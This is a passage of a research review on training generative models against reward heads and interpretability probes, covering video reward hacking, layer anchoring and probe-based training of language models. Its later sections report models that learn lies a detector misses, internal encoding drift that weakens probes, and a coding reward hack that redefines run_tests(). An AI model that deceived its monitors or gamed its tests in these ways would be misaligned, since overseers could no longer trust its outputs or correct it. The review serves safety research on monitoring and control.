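Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos with clear motion, and imaging quality measures defects such as blur. The spread compares the distances between neighbouring generated videos, in the features that the head scores, with those between neighbouring real videos. As the reward rose, most videos stopped moving and their features bunched together. The score for how consistent the subject looks from frame to frame rose from 96.35 to 97.59, but only because the frames of a nearly still video look alike.

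Real videos kept an average score of about 0.55 throughout. If the first eight blocks had learned to encode all videos in a way the head scores highly, the real videos' scores would have risen too. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from changes in the generated videos, although the encoding could have changed for those videos alone. Scoring the generated videos with a saved copy of the original blocks would separate the two effects.

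The paper's results for fixed rewards don't all agree. The table comparing training methods gives a dynamic degree of 67.06 and an imaging quality of 60.01 at update 500, and an appendix table gives 68.1 and 60.0. In both, motion was preserved but image quality dropped, the reverse of the run above. The appendix also says that during training with the same original loss, the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. A fixed head may fail in different ways in different runs, so a single quality measure could miss the damage.

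Su and colleagues trace the failure to the generated videos leaving the region where the head had training examples. In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, real and generated videos were almost perfectly separable in the head's features. Only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours belonged to the other group, whereas two fully mixed groups of equal size would give about 50%. Real videos covered the whole range of scores, while generated ones clustered in a region that the head scored at about 0.9 and where it had been trained on no preference labels. The paper doesn't report the same measurement before training, when generated videos already scored higher than real ones, so part of the separation may have existed from the start.

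The researchers also repeated the experiment with heads on four different blocks.

| | Block 4 | Block 8 | Block 12 | Block 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable updates | 420 | 850 | 510 | 290 |
| Accuracy on preference pairs (%) | 68.2 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| Correlation with imaging quality | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Stable updates are those before the dynamic degree fell below 30%. Unlike the *DiT-Reward* and DiNa-LRM runs, this comparison gives some direct evidence that the readout layer affects how long a generator can train stably. Block 8 was best on every measure. Its accuracy was only 2.3 points higher than block 12's, but training with its head stayed stable for 340 more updates.

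Accuracy alone can't explain how soon a head fails, because the head on block 16 was more accurate than the one on block 4 but failed sooner. Perhaps an inaccurate head has more errors to exploit, while a deeper head lets training alter more of the blocks that feed into it. That would favour putting the head on a fairly early block where it is still accurate. But the paper gives one figure per block, with no repeated runs, and it didn't test any block after 16. Since the final block wasn't tested, the results can't show that an intermediate layer is safer than the last one.

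### Refitting the head and anchoring the generator

CORE's main remedy is to keep retraining the head on what the generator currently produces. The generator stays frozen while the head takes ten training steps on fresh videos, then the head stays frozen while the generator takes one. Writing r for the head's output before the sigmoid, the head's loss is

log(1 + e^(r_generated − r_good)) + 0.5 · log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

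Here "good" and "bad" are real videos that people preferred or rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to two comparisons. Without the comparison between real videos, the head could succeed just by distinguishing real videos from generated ones, perhaps through artefacts that no viewer would notice.

The generator's main loss is max(0, r_good − r_generated). If the head scores the good real video 0.4 and the generated one 0.1, the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the generated video also scores 0.4, and a higher score doesn't reduce it further. The loss was zero on 44% of the generator's steps. An earlier version of the loss used a fixed target of 0.9. The refitted head never gave a score that high, so the earlier loss kept pushing the generator at every step.

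Two anchors limit how far the generator can move. The data anchor is its original training loss on real videos, which also slows drift in the blocks that the head reads. The feature anchor pulls each generated video towards the preferred real video for the same prompt. If d is the distance between their features at the head, this loss is

1 − e^(−d²/(2σ²))

where σ is a constant that sets the scale. The loss is zero when the features match and levels off at 1 when they are far apart.

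Refitting the head with a fixed target and no feature anchor failed. In one run, dynamic degree rose from 68 to 89.67 by update 300, then fell to 19.44 by update 750. A refitted head can evidently adapt to the generator's outputs even as they get worse. Switching to a relative target helped. After 100 updates from the same checkpoint, dynamic degree was 69.44 with the relative target and 56.94 with the fixed one. The feature anchor added another 12 to 15 points.

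In the table that compares training methods, the full system reached a dynamic degree of 86.72 and an imaging quality of 64.40 at update 600. The appendix gives somewhat lower figures for both. The average of six quality measures rose from 81.38 for the original generator to 84.05. All of that gain came from dynamic degree, which measures motion, while the other five measures fell by about half a point on average.

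Much of the extra motion may also come from the feature anchor rather than the reward. Su and colleagues explain that this anchor leads the generator to copy the camera and object movement of the paired real video. They don't report a run with both anchors but without the reward, which would show how much the head contributes. The results are still good evidence that the full system prevents the rapid collapse, but weaker evidence that a refitted head teaches the generator what people like.

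A head used in training can't also serve as an independent check on the result, because its score reflects its latest refit and the generator has just trained on that score. To learn what the layers still encode, an operator also needs a probe held out of training.

### Anchoring a reward model's layers

Hidden states can also drift too far when a developer fine-tunes a reward model on narrow data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on preference labels from much smaller models, then tested them on preference datasets from other sources. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the squared difference between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original model, averaged over coordinates and response tokens.

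The default version applies the penalty to the last layer, which the reward head reads. Another version applies it at 50% and 75% of the model's depth. A penalty at 75% depth sends no gradient to the layers above it, so the top quarter of the layers can still adapt freely. The table shows by how many percentage points Llama reward models outperformed the smaller model that labelled their training data. The Llama models' training data came from HelpSteer3, not from the other two datasets.

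| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Penalty on middle layers | 2.14 | 4.42 | 8.22 |
| Penalty on the last layer | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |

All three penalties helped. Anchoring the last layer worked better on two datasets, and anchoring the middle layers worked very slightly better on the third. This comparison covers one model family and one training dataset, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about depth. Le and colleagues also tried three penalty strengths, and the weakest worked best, which suggests that a strong anchor also blocks useful learning.

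Anchoring didn't always give positive transfer. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points lower than its weak teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the layer or the strength of the penalty didn't fix it. The method added about 14% to training time in one typical run and adds no time when the reward model is in use.

An anchor on the readout layer should also help an older monitoring head stay accurate. If a hidden state moves from h to h′, a linear head's score before the sigmoid changes by w · (h′ − h), which can't exceed the length of w times the length of the move. With w = (1, −1), whose length is 1.41, a move of 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.14. But Le and colleagues didn't test monitoring heads, and a penalty discourages large moves but doesn't rule them out.

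An anchor can also favour the wrong kind of change. In the two-dimensional example, moving harmful states from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) makes the old probe miss them and incurs a penalty of 2 under ANCHOR. Moving them to (−1, −1) removes the information and incurs a penalty of 4. An anchor alone would therefore penalise the evasive change less, which is a reason to combine it with refitting.

### Detaching the head

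A stop-gradient prevents a head from changing the backbone, but it also prevents the backbone from learning from the head's errors. The best tests of this trade-off come from robots and self-driving cars, where the head is an action expert, a smaller network that reads the keys and values from the backbone's attention layers and outputs movements. Developers have to make the same choice about an action expert's gradients as about a reward head's.

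Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue for blocking gradients from the action expert to the backbone. The action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients can disrupt what the backbone learned in pretraining. In their experiments, letting these gradients through slowed training and made robots worse at following instructions. For example, one robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

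Driess and colleagues' solution combines a stop-gradient with a second task for the backbone, which learns to predict the same movements in the form of discrete tokens. The second task is essential because the original backbone had never learned to control a robot. When they froze the backbone completely, the robot's performance was 0%.

Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, tested the stop-gradient and the second task, predicting action tokens, separately. They trained four versions of a driving model, one for every combination of the two, with the design otherwise unchanged. In open-loop tests, which compare a predicted path with a recorded one, the stop-gradient made little difference if the backbone also learned to predict action tokens. Without the tokens, letting the gradients through cut the error by about 25%.

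In closed-loop tests, the model drives through a simulator, and its mistakes affect the rest of the drive. When the backbone and the action expert trained together from the start, letting the gradients through to the backbone increased the distance covered along the route by about 17% with action tokens and 40% without them. Hancock and colleagues conclude that detaching should depend on what else the backbone is learning and should not be the default.

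These results probably carry over to reward and value heads while they are learning to fit outside labels. An action expert's loss compares its output with a recorded movement, so the backbone can lower that loss only by helping to predict the movement. Reward models trained on human comparisons also fit outside labels, and fine-tuning the backbone made *DiT-Reward* much more accurate. There is much less reason to expect this when the loss only rewards a higher score from a fixed head, since in the CORE runs that loss fell quickly while the videos got worse.

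A monitoring head usually must not change the model's behaviour, so its developer has good reason to detach it. If the head needs better features than the frozen layers provide, the developer can fine-tune a separate copy of some layers for monitoring, as Cunningham and colleagues did with the final layer.

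## What happens when language models are trained on a probe's score

A probe's score takes almost no compute, which makes it a tempting training signal for qualities that are hard to check, such as honesty and factual accuracy. The video generator in *CORE* quickly learned to raise a fixed head's score while its videos got worse. Results with language models have been more varied. One model became more accurate while its probes kept working. Others learned to lie in wording that the probe missed, or came to represent their cheating differently internally. Much depended on whether a model could get more reward by misbehaving undetected than by behaving well.

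### Telling a change in wording from a change in encoding

Suppose a probe's average score for a model's false answers falls from 0.9 before training to 0.3 afterwards. The model may now phrase false answers in a way that the probe misses, or its layers may encode the same answers differently. A researcher can find out which by running the same text through the model's versions from before and after training and comparing the probe's scores.

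Let x be a false answer from before training and y one from afterwards. Write s_old for the probe's score on the original model's hidden states and s_new for its score on the trained model's. The total change is then

s_new(y) − s_old(x) = [s_old(y) − s_old(x)] + [s_new(y) − s_old(y)]

The first bracket measures the change in wording, since it compares two texts in one model. The second compares two models on the same text to measure the change in encoding. If the original model's hidden states for the new answers score 0.7, wording accounts for 0.2 of the drop and encoding for 0.4. The same comparison on honest answers serves as a control. If their scores also fell by 0.4, the probe may still rank answers correctly and need only a new threshold.

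Testing more than one probe also helps. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the old probe failed after training, but a fresh one still worked. A held-out probe, which the researcher trains beforehand but doesn't use to train the language model, shows whether the damage extends beyond the probe that supplied the signal.

Some researchers have deliberately rewarded models for evading a monitor. These experiments test whether models can evade one, but they do not show what ordinary training would produce.

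### How *Features as Rewards* finds and grades false claims

A chatbot that writes a long answer about a court case may invent names, dates or citations. Checking every claim with a web search is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire trained probes to imitate such checks, then used the probes' scores to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer chat model.

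Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels. It split about 77,000 of Gemma's answers into nearly 5 million verifiable claims and checked each one twice with web search. If the two verdicts disagreed, the researchers treated the claim as undecided. About 23% of the claims, or roughly 15 per answer, were unsupported, and the paper calls these hallucinations.

With the probes in place, the system works like this:

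1. A small transformer reads layer 20 and predicts, at each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before. This divides the answer into claims.
2. An attention probe reads layers 20 and 30 and estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. The system flags claims that score at least 0.7.
3. Gemma receives each flagged claim in a separate context and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
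4. A reward probe grades the result. One probe grades corrections from layer 20, and another grades retractions from layers 20 and 30.

In one answer, Gemma wrote that in 2005 the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying part of Alstom. It retracted this by writing that it knew of no such decision from that year. Gemini accepted the retraction because the real decision came in 2019.

The researchers trained the reward probes on about 630,000 corrections and retractions graded by Gemini. The original Gemma was much better at retracting than at correcting. Only 14.7% of its corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of its retractions withdrew the right thing. A model rewarded equally for both would probably learn to retract everything, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the probe's score for each retraction and multiplied the result by 0.65. The penalty grew when more than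 40% of the responses were retractions. For example, a retraction with a probe score of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.10 would get a reward of (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.65 = 0.52. The reward for a correction could be as high as 0.95.

The adjustment seems to have been necessary. After 60 training steps, Gemma correctly retracted about half of the flagged hallucinations and fixed fewer than 3%. By step 360, it correctly retracted 36% and fixed 16.5%.

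The probes don't measure whether a response is readable or specific, and a model trained on their scores could exploit that. Copies of the original Gemma therefore judge these qualities separately. An unreadable response gets a reward of −0.2 and a vague one gets 0, whatever its probe score.

### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, all four probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the text written by the model being trained. The reward therefore depends only on the text, which means the ∇R term from the previous section is zero and the reward does not favour a change in encoding. The frozen copy also gives the probes the kind of hidden states they were trained on.

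This method requires keeping a second model in memory, but it was still far cheaper than using Gemini with web search. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps. They estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000.

A frozen copy does not stop Gemma from learning phrases that make the probe score a wrong correction as right. To rule this out without relying on the probes, the researchers had Gemini grade the final results using web search. By Gemini's grades, the original model properly handled about 17% of correctly flagged hallucinations, and the trained model about 52%. Most of that improvement must therefore be real, at least by Gemini's standards, though Gemini had also supplied the probes' labels. The researchers checked more than 500 of Gemini's verdicts and grades by hand.

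### What the 58% reduction includes

The paper's main result is that hallucinations fell by 58%. This describes the trained model together with its probes, on 999 questions written to draw out long factual answers. On its own, the trained model produced only 10% fewer hallucinations than the original. (Even that is interesting, because the reward covered only the responses to flagged claims and not the original answers.)

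Another 35 points came from inserting each correction or retraction while Gemma was still writing the answer. Gemma then made fewer unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The last 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves, minus the harm they did to true claims.

The original model produced 17.5 hallucinations per answer. With the full system, the trained model still produced 9.6. It fixed or retracted 3.1 of these and wrongly changed 0.9 true claims, which leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4, a 58% reduction. This calculation counts a retraction as much as a correction, even if the retraction only tells the user to check the source.

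Much of the benefit also appears without training on the probes' scores. The table gives the overall reduction for several configurations. The paper reports all of these figures except the 57%, which is calculated from its per-run results.

| Configuration | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Trained model, no probes | 10% |
| Trained model, responses recorded but not inserted | 31% |
| Original model, responses inserted | 31% |
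| Model fine-tuned on the probes' training data, responses inserted | 39% |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 57% |
| Trained model, responses inserted, best of 32 attempts | 58% |

Comparing the third and fifth rows, training on the probes' scores added about 26 points. The 32 attempts per claim added very little.

The remaining caveats are smaller. Answers with inserted responses contained about 7% fewer claims, so a little of the reduction may come from saying less. In about 3% of answers, a wrong retraction near the start derailed the rest of the answer. In one, Gemma kept discussing a real Supreme Court case but repeatedly broke off to write that it had never heard of the case. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

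Training also made Gemma change almost every true claim that the probe flagged by mistake. The original model left such claims unchanged 29% to 44% of the time. Training did not reward keeping a claim, so the model learned to change whatever the probe flagged. This would have been a serious problem if the probe had raised more false alarms.

### Whether the probes still worked as monitors

In use, the flagging probes read the trained model's own hidden states, because running a second copy of the model would double the memory needed. Without inserted responses, they worked almost as well on the trained model as on the original, catching about 61% of hallucinations compared with 62%, with 1.3 false alarms per answer compared with 1.2. With inserted responses, the share they caught fell from 62% to 56%.

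This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training rewarded Gemma for its scores on the reward probes, never for getting past the flagging probes. Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes by using them to choose the best of 32 responses, first from the trained model's hidden states and then from the frozen copy's. In both cases, the chosen responses fixed or properly retracted 55% of correctly flagged hallucinations. The text was identical both times, so any change in encoding was too small to affect which responses the probes scored highest, though the absolute scores could still have shifted.

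The results don't include fresh or held-out probes. The researchers conclude that in this case learning the intended behaviour was easier for Gemma than evading the probes, and add that more training might change this.

### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested fresh and held-out probes. They used Gemma-3-1B before any alignment training and asked it to reply to toxic online comments. Each linear probe was trained on layer 20 activations, averaged over the reply, from 500 replies labelled by a text classifier. They compared two ways of using the probes.

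The first was direct preference optimization. The original model wrote five replies to each comment, and the replies with the lowest and highest probe scores formed the training pair. The probe only selected the pairs, so no gradient passed through it. A control model was trained on pairs chosen by the text classifier instead.

The second was ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, with the probe's toxicity score added to the loss. Here the gradient ran through the probe into the hidden states, which is the most direct way to train a model to evade the probe. The last three columns of the table give AUROC after training.

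| Training | Toxic replies | Old probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs from the text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe's penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
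| Fine-tuning with ten probes' penalties | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% or 23% of replies were toxic. All three preference methods reduced this, and training on probes damaged other probes less than training on the text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores favors keeping the features that separate good replies from bad ones. The difference could also be due to chance, because they ran each method once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. When only 11% of a model's replies are toxic, there are also few toxic replies to test a probe on.

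The fine-tuning penalty barely worked, and the gap of three replies in 100 is well within sampling error. But the AUROCs show a mild form of the pattern expected from a direct gradient. When the model was trained against one probe, that probe's AUROC dropped to 0.942 while a fresh probe reached 0.973, so toxicity remained easy to read along a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz think most scores moved down together, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the old probe's accuracy.

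Using ten probes instead of one helped in preference training but not in fine-tuning, where the researchers cycled through the probes one at a time. The ten probes were fairly different from each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. But they and the held-out probes all read the same layer and were trained on the same kind of data, so a weakness they all shared could have gone unnoticed.

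### Sycophancy penalties and lie detectors

An earlier experiment is often grouped with these. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to stop a chatbot from praising a poem because the user likes it. They attached a linear probe to layer 16 of a reward model, trained it on about 400 examples of sycophantic and neutral answers, and subtracted its output S from the usual reward R:

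new reward = R − λS

They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much between answers as the reward did. The chatbot wrote up to 32 answers, and the system returned the one with the highest new reward. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often feedback became more positive when the user liked a poem with how often it did when the user disliked it. Choosing among more answers widened the gap between these two rates under the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a large open reward model, but narrowed it under the new reward.

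Wehner and Fritz cite this work as early evidence that penalties during training can reduce sycophancy, but the chatbot's weights didn't change, so its hidden states couldn't drift. The result shows that the probe could pick out less sycophantic answers from a small set, which is a much weaker test than training.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran a stronger test in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant could answer a question honestly or with a lie that its own background information contradicted. They trained a linear lie detector on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B using 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. They scored a lie the detector missed at 2 points, the truth at 1 and a lie it caught at −1. This imitates human raters who prefer a pleasant lie unless something warns them.

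Cundy and Gleave trained one set of models on the labelled pairs with direct preference optimization. They trained another set with GRPO, using a reward model trained on the same labels. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

GRPO models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, but were mostly honest when it caught more than 90%. Models trained on fixed pairs lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates.

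A short calculation suggests that the GRPO models had learned which lies escape detection. If the detector catches a share p of lies and a model can't tell which, a lie earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying has a lower expected reward than honesty once the probability of detection, p, exceeds one-third. The models kept lying at detection rates of 60% and more. This could give them a higher reward than honesty only if they told lies that the detector was especially likely to miss. GRPO makes this easier to learn because the model tries several answers to the same question and gets a score for each.

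Cundy and Gleave also varied the strength of a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities from those of the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same evasive template, which began with a note about responding with caution.

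The detector always read the original model's hidden states, so the evasion that Cundy and Gleave measured had to come from the trained models' wording. Reading from a frozen copy didn't prevent it. Their experiments can't show whether training also changed the models' encoding. A lower threshold could still have caught many of the lies, because the lies' scores fell below the training threshold but often stayed above those of honest answers. It would also have raised more false alarms.

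### Probe penalties against reward hacking

The experiments on reward hacking come closest to how a developer might use a probe in reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* (2025) describes a benchmark in which the language model Qwen3-4B solves programming problems. The environment checks each solution with a function called run_tests(), but a solution can replace this function by defining its own run_tests(). Qwen almost never exploited this before training, but it did so on 79% of test problems after 200 steps of GRPO.

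The simplest use of a probe is to subtract points from every answer it flags. *Steering RL Training* reports that this worked perfectly in all three runs, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate on the answers written during training. Removing flagged answers from training, which the post calls screening, failed in one of three runs.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended the benchmark to ten runs per method and 400 steps. Their results were much less encouraging, as most runs with a probe penalty still ended in reward hacking. One likely reason is that the 2025 probe was trained on examples of this loophole, while their standard probe was trained on other datasets, as it would have to be if the developer didn't know about the loophole. When they trained a probe on hacks from three earlier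 runs, it suppressed the hacking again.

They also compared the trained and original models on identical text to separate changes in wording from changes in encoding. Qwen first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Its encoding changed only after hacking had become common. By the end of training, the probe scored its hidden states 0.24 lower than the original model's on the same text.

No gradient from the penalty passed through the probe, so this drift came from reward alone. Earlier work had found such shifts when the loss was backpropagated directly through a probe. Here, the probe read the hidden states of the model being trained rather than those of a frozen copy. Answers that scored low under the model's current encoding received more reward, and reinforcing them probably strengthened the encoding that produced those low scores.

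Drift could also occur without any failure visible in the model's behaviour. The probe trained on earlier hacks showed no drift when Wong and colleagues repeated the three runs that had supplied its training data. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems, it suppressed the hacking, but its score on identical text fell by 0.32.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but caused more drift. When a penalty proportional to the score was given double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers with low probe scores. Screening caused no drift, presumably because the model can't learn from a flagged answer what would have lowered its score. But screening didn't prevent Qwen from learning hacks that the probe had always missed.

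A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and one that was 70% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, unlike a real probe's consistent ones. In a separate task, Qwen earned points for detailed biographies and could earn more by inventing facts. A probe that caught 68% of bad answers in its own training data caught only about 30% of those that emerged during Qwen's training.

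The next table compares all these experiments. "None reported" means that the main results include no such test.

| Study | Readout layer | Training method | Change in behaviour | Old probe afterwards | Fresh probe | Held-out probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 20 and 30 of 48 | Reinforcement learning, probes on a frozen copy | 10% fewer hallucinations alone, 58% fewer with the full system | Flagging recall 61%, from 62%; reward probes chose equally well | None reported | None reported |
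| Wehner and Fritz | 20 | Preference pairs from one probe | Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% | AUROC 0.977 | 0.926 | 0.938 |
| Wehner and Fritz | 20 | Fine-tuning with a gradient through one probe | 35% toxic, against 38% without the penalty | AUROC 0.942 | 0.973 | 0.947 |
| Papadatos and Freedman | 16 of the reward model | None, only selection among answers | Less sycophantic feedback | Model unchanged | Not applicable | Not applicable |
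| Cundy and Gleave | Middle | GRPO on labels from a weak detector | Over 85% lies | Missed most lies at its training threshold | None reported | None reported |
| Cundy and Gleave | Middle | Preference pairs | Under 25% lies | Scores raised, but overlapping with honest answers | None reported | None reported |
| *Steering RL Training* | Not named in the main text | GRPO with a penalty | No hacking in three runs | About 80% accurate during training | None reported | None reported |
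| Wong and colleagues | One layer, not named in the main text | GRPO with a penalty | Most of ten runs still hacked | Score on identical text fell by 0.24 | None reported | None reported |
| Wong and colleagues | The same | GRPO with screening | Some runs still hacked | No drift | None reported | None reported |

None of these experiments trained the same model on probes at different depths, so they can't show whether an intermediate layer withstands training better than the last one.

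### Should developers train on their monitors?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, calls training a model against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", a name that Wehner and Fritz repeat. Mowshowitz argues that developers need these tools to check the model, and that training against them makes them unreliable. If a developer trains a model against a lie detector, a low score may mean that the model is honest or that it is lying in a way the detector can't see, and the developer can no longer tell which.

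Cundy and Gleave's results come close to demonstrating this. Their weakly monitored models lied in nearly every answer, and the detector rarely flagged the lies. Wong and colleagues add that a probe can lose accuracy even when the model's behaviour looks fine. However, Prasad and colleagues' probes remained nearly as useful as before, and Wehner and Fritz could restore detection by training new probes.

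Training a fresh toxicity probe after each change to the model is easy, because a text classifier can label toxic replies. Fresh probes matter most for deception but are harder to train there, since the developer may want a probe precisely because nobody can label the new model's lies from the text. Keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will still work afterward. In Wehner and Fritz's single comparison, training on the text classifier left probes working less well than training on the probes did.

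Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the 2026 benchmark, has argued that training against such tools is an important research area. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's warning about relying on a monitor after training against it, because an experiment on a small open model doesn't compromise a monitor that anyone depends on. The findings so far would also have been hard to predict. Three runs suggested that probe penalties work, but ten runs with a different probe suggested that they usually don't. The main risk is that publishing such research encourages developers to adopt the practice. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge this risk but prefer open discussion to leaving companies to test the same methods privately.

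Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends training on interpretability signals only under certain conditions. Goodfire goes further and proposes it as a general way to teach qualities that are hard to verify. Its main safeguard is to have the probe read a frozen copy of the model. This removes the reward for changing the encoding, a problem Wong and colleagues ran into. But Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and their GRPO models still evaded it by changing their wording.

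Different incentives probably explain the different outcomes. Prasad and colleagues did not reward Gemma for hallucinating, so evading the probes had no advantage over a good correction except that it might be easier. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth. Human raters often reward confident or flattering answers, so ordinary preference training of a chatbot may be closer to Cundy and Gleave's setup. A developer who wants to train on a probe therefore needs to consider what the rest of the reward encourages, and needs an expensive but independent check, such as the web searches Prasad and colleagues ran with Gemini.

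A common compromise is to train on some monitors and reserve others for checking. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, and the held-out toxicity probes did stay accurate. The best evidence against relying on it comes from monitors that read text. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen against a language model acting as a judge, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43 points in the three runs they examined. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same answers. Evasion learned against one monitor can therefore work on others that share its weaknesses. A reserved probe is more useful if it differs from the training probe in data, design and perhaps layer.

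A reserved monitor also loses its independence if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes it. Suppose each training run has a 20% chance of producing a model that misbehaves in a way the monitor misses, and every other run produces a model that fails. A developer who tries up to three runs has a 49% chance of ending up with a misbehaving model that passes.

Investigating the cause of an alarm is safer than putting the probe's score into the reward. If the score for reward hacking starts to rise during training, the developer can stop, find the tasks that the model has suddenly begun to pass, and read its answers. In Qwen's case, the developer would have found the redefined run_tests() function in those answers and could then have repaired the environment.
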